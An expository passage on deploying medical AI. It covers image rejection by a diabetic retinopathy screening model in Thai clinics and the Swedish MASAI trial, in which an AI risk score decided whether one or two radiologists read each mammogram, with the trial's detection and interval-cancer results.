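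### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Medical screening provides more cases, and a doubtful image can go to a specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but a photograph of the back of the eye reveals the damage early. In tests on stored images, a Google model graded such photographs about as well as specialists did. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the model.

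The system did not grade photographs of poor quality, which is a form of selective prediction. It rejected 393 of the 1,838 images from the first six months, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so the photographs were often blurred or dim. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought a person could read.

The original protocol required patients with a rejected photograph to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. If each patient has one photograph per eye and the system rejects 21% of photographs, then between 21% and 42% of patients will have at least one rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs are rejected. The researchers later changed the protocol so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images first.

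Abstaining was probably right for many of these images, since a patient wrongly graded as healthy could lose their sight. But the developers had measured accuracy on images good enough to grade, and the clinics' lighting largely determined how many images met that standard. A robot tested only in good light could have the same problem and spend much of its time stopped.

### A score that decides how many radiologists look

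The Swedish MASAI trial tested using a model's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which a model first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and, for the riskier scans, marks on the suspicious areas.

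If a tenth of scans get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% reduction. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported an actual reduction of 44%. The group with the model also had more cancers detected (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and about the same rate of false alarms (1.5%, compared with 1.4%).

The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 18%, but it did not show that the model reduced interval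 cancers.

This is stronger evidence than the robotaxi comparison in one respect, because women were assigned to groups at random and nobody had to adjust for differences between them. However, it comes from a single national programme and one commercial model, and it tests the model and radiologists together. If the model confidently gives a scan with a tumour a low score, one radiologist still reads the scan instead of two. When a driverless car confidently labels a closed lane as open, usually nobody checks.
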